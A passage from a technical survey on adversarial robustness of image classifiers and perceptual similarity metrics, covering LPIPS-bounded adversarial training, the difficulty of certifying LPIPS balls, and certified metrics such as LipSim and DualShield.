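The correlation of 0.94 is between averages over many pictures, so LPIPS may be worse at predicting what people see in a single picture. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed 27% of the Lagrangian attacks but 9% of the Perceptual PGD attacks, perhaps partly because Perceptual PGD doesn't use the whole limit. The study also didn't include ordinary blur or brightness changes, so its support for LPIPS as a measure of visibility is less direct for changes in the scene or the camera than for attacks.

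### Training against LPIPS-bounded changes

Laidlaw and colleagues then replaced the L2 ball in adversarial training with an LPIPS ball. They computed the distance with either a fixed AlexNet or the classifier they were training. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100, with each attack at its medium strength. "All five" is the share of pictures classified correctly under every attack (per-pixel, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring).

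| Training | Clean | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Lagrangian LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Per-pixel | 81.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS, fixed AlexNet | 75.7 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| LPIPS, the classifier itself | 72.6 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

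The LPIPS-trained networks were not trained on any of the five attacks. With the fixed AlexNet, LPIPS training matched L2 training on L2 attacks and clean pictures, and did better on warping and recolouring. This is good evidence that a feature distance covers a wider range of hard-to-see changes than a pixel norm does.

The gains on ordinary corruptions are smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues scored each network by how far its accuracy drops from clean to corrupted pictures, relative to the drop for an ordinary AlexNet, so lower scores are better. On the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, the score for blur was 0.57 after ordinary training, 0.36 after L2 training, and 0.36 and 0.35 after the two kinds of LPIPS training. For weather, a group that includes fog and brightness, the scores were 0.56, 0.71, 0.60 and 0.61. LPIPS training does much less harm here than L2 training, but ordinary training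 still scores best. The scores also leave out the accuracy that robust training loses on clean pictures, which was more than 13 points.

### Why an LPIPS ball is hard to certify

The last step of bound propagation finds the minimum of a linear function over the allowed set. A short formula gives this minimum when the set is an L2 ball or a per-pixel box. The shape of the LPIPS ball, the set of all x′ with ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε, depends on every layer of the feature network. The ball need not be convex, so the average of two allowed pictures may lie outside it.

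Very close to x, the ball is nearly an ellipsoid, ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ ε, where J is the matrix of the features' derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Under this approximation, the best step for an attack points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, but JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries for a 224×224 colour picture. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step without building the matrix, using five rounds of an iterative method. If a step leaves the ball, they can only approximately return the picture to it. Changing how the picture is returned lowered one network's accuracy under Perceptual PGD from 45.2% to 28.7%, so a weak search can make a network look more robust than it is.

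At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, even a better verifier could prove few of these networks' predictions robust, because the Lagrangian attack reduced the most robust ImageNet-100 classifier to 2.4% accuracy.

An easy way to get a certificate in LPIPS distance is to build a classifier that takes φ(x) as its input. The LPIPS ball then lies inside an ordinary L2 ball around φ(x), and a Lipschitz classifier on the features has a certified radius of M/(√2 · L) in LPIPS units. But the certificate is only as meaningful as the feature network. If an invisible change to the image moves φ(x) out of the ball, the certificate doesn't cover the altered image.

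### Perceptual metrics with a certificate

Invisible changes to a picture can mislead even the best current metrics. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested DreamSim, which combines features from three large vision networks and computes the distance between two pictures as one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature lists. Each example in the test set, NIGHT, has a reference picture and two variations, and records which variation people found more similar to the reference. Random guessing scores 50%. In the table, an attack program changes only the reference picture, within an L2 limit.

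| Metric | No attack | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 61.8 |

DreamSim agrees with people on 96.2% of unaltered examples, but an L2 change of norm 2 reverses nearly all of its choices.

LipSim replaces DreamSim's three networks with a single Lipschitz network f, which Ghazanfari and colleagues trained to imitate DreamSim's features and then adjusted on NIGHT. Its constant is at most 1, and a final step scales every feature list to length 1. For such lists, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance between them, so

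d(x, x + δ) = ½‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂² ≤ ½‖δ‖₂²

A change of L2 norm 1 can therefore move a picture by at most 0.5. On DreamSim, attacks of that norm moved ImageNet pictures by about 0.6 on average, a distance that DreamSim also gives for pairs of pictures showing quite different things.

The choice between two variations A and B has a certificate too. If M is the difference between their distances from the reference, the choice stays the same for every change to the reference smaller than

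R = M / ‖f(A) − f(B)‖₂

For M = 0.1 and variations whose features are 0.5 apart, R is 0.2. The general rule for Lipschitz classifiers gives only 0.05, because it doesn't use the fact that A and B stay fixed.

The version of LipSim trained for the largest margins agreed with people on 82.9% of examples. It had a certificate for the correct choice on 66.4% of examples at a radius of 36/255, 44.9% at 72/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. Earlier certificates for perceptual metrics used randomized smoothing. According to Ghazanfari and colleagues, these are very loose because their proofs rely on the triangle inequality, which perceptual metrics generally violate.

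All of these radii are pixel L2 distances. LipSim's certificate proves that the metric is stable under small pixel changes, but not that a classifier is stable under changes that are small under the metric. The certificate is also not useful for most lighting changes. Brightening a 224×224 picture by two levels is a change with an L2 norm of 3.0, so the certificate only guarantees that LipSim's distance changes by at most 3.0, and that distance can never exceed 2.

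Making LipSim robust also lowers its agreement with people by about ten points. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) questions whether a metric with such a drop in agreement is useful in practice, such as for filtering out unwanted images. It reports that a robust version of DINO predicts human choices better than the original. That robustness comes from adversarial training, which provides no certificate.

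*Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies L2 certificates to perceptual hashes, short codes that let a program recognise near-copies of a known picture. Its method, DualShield, works with an existing hash without retraining. For each matching pair, it computes an L2 radius within which no change to the submitted picture can break the match. The paper relies on tests for other edits and attacks.
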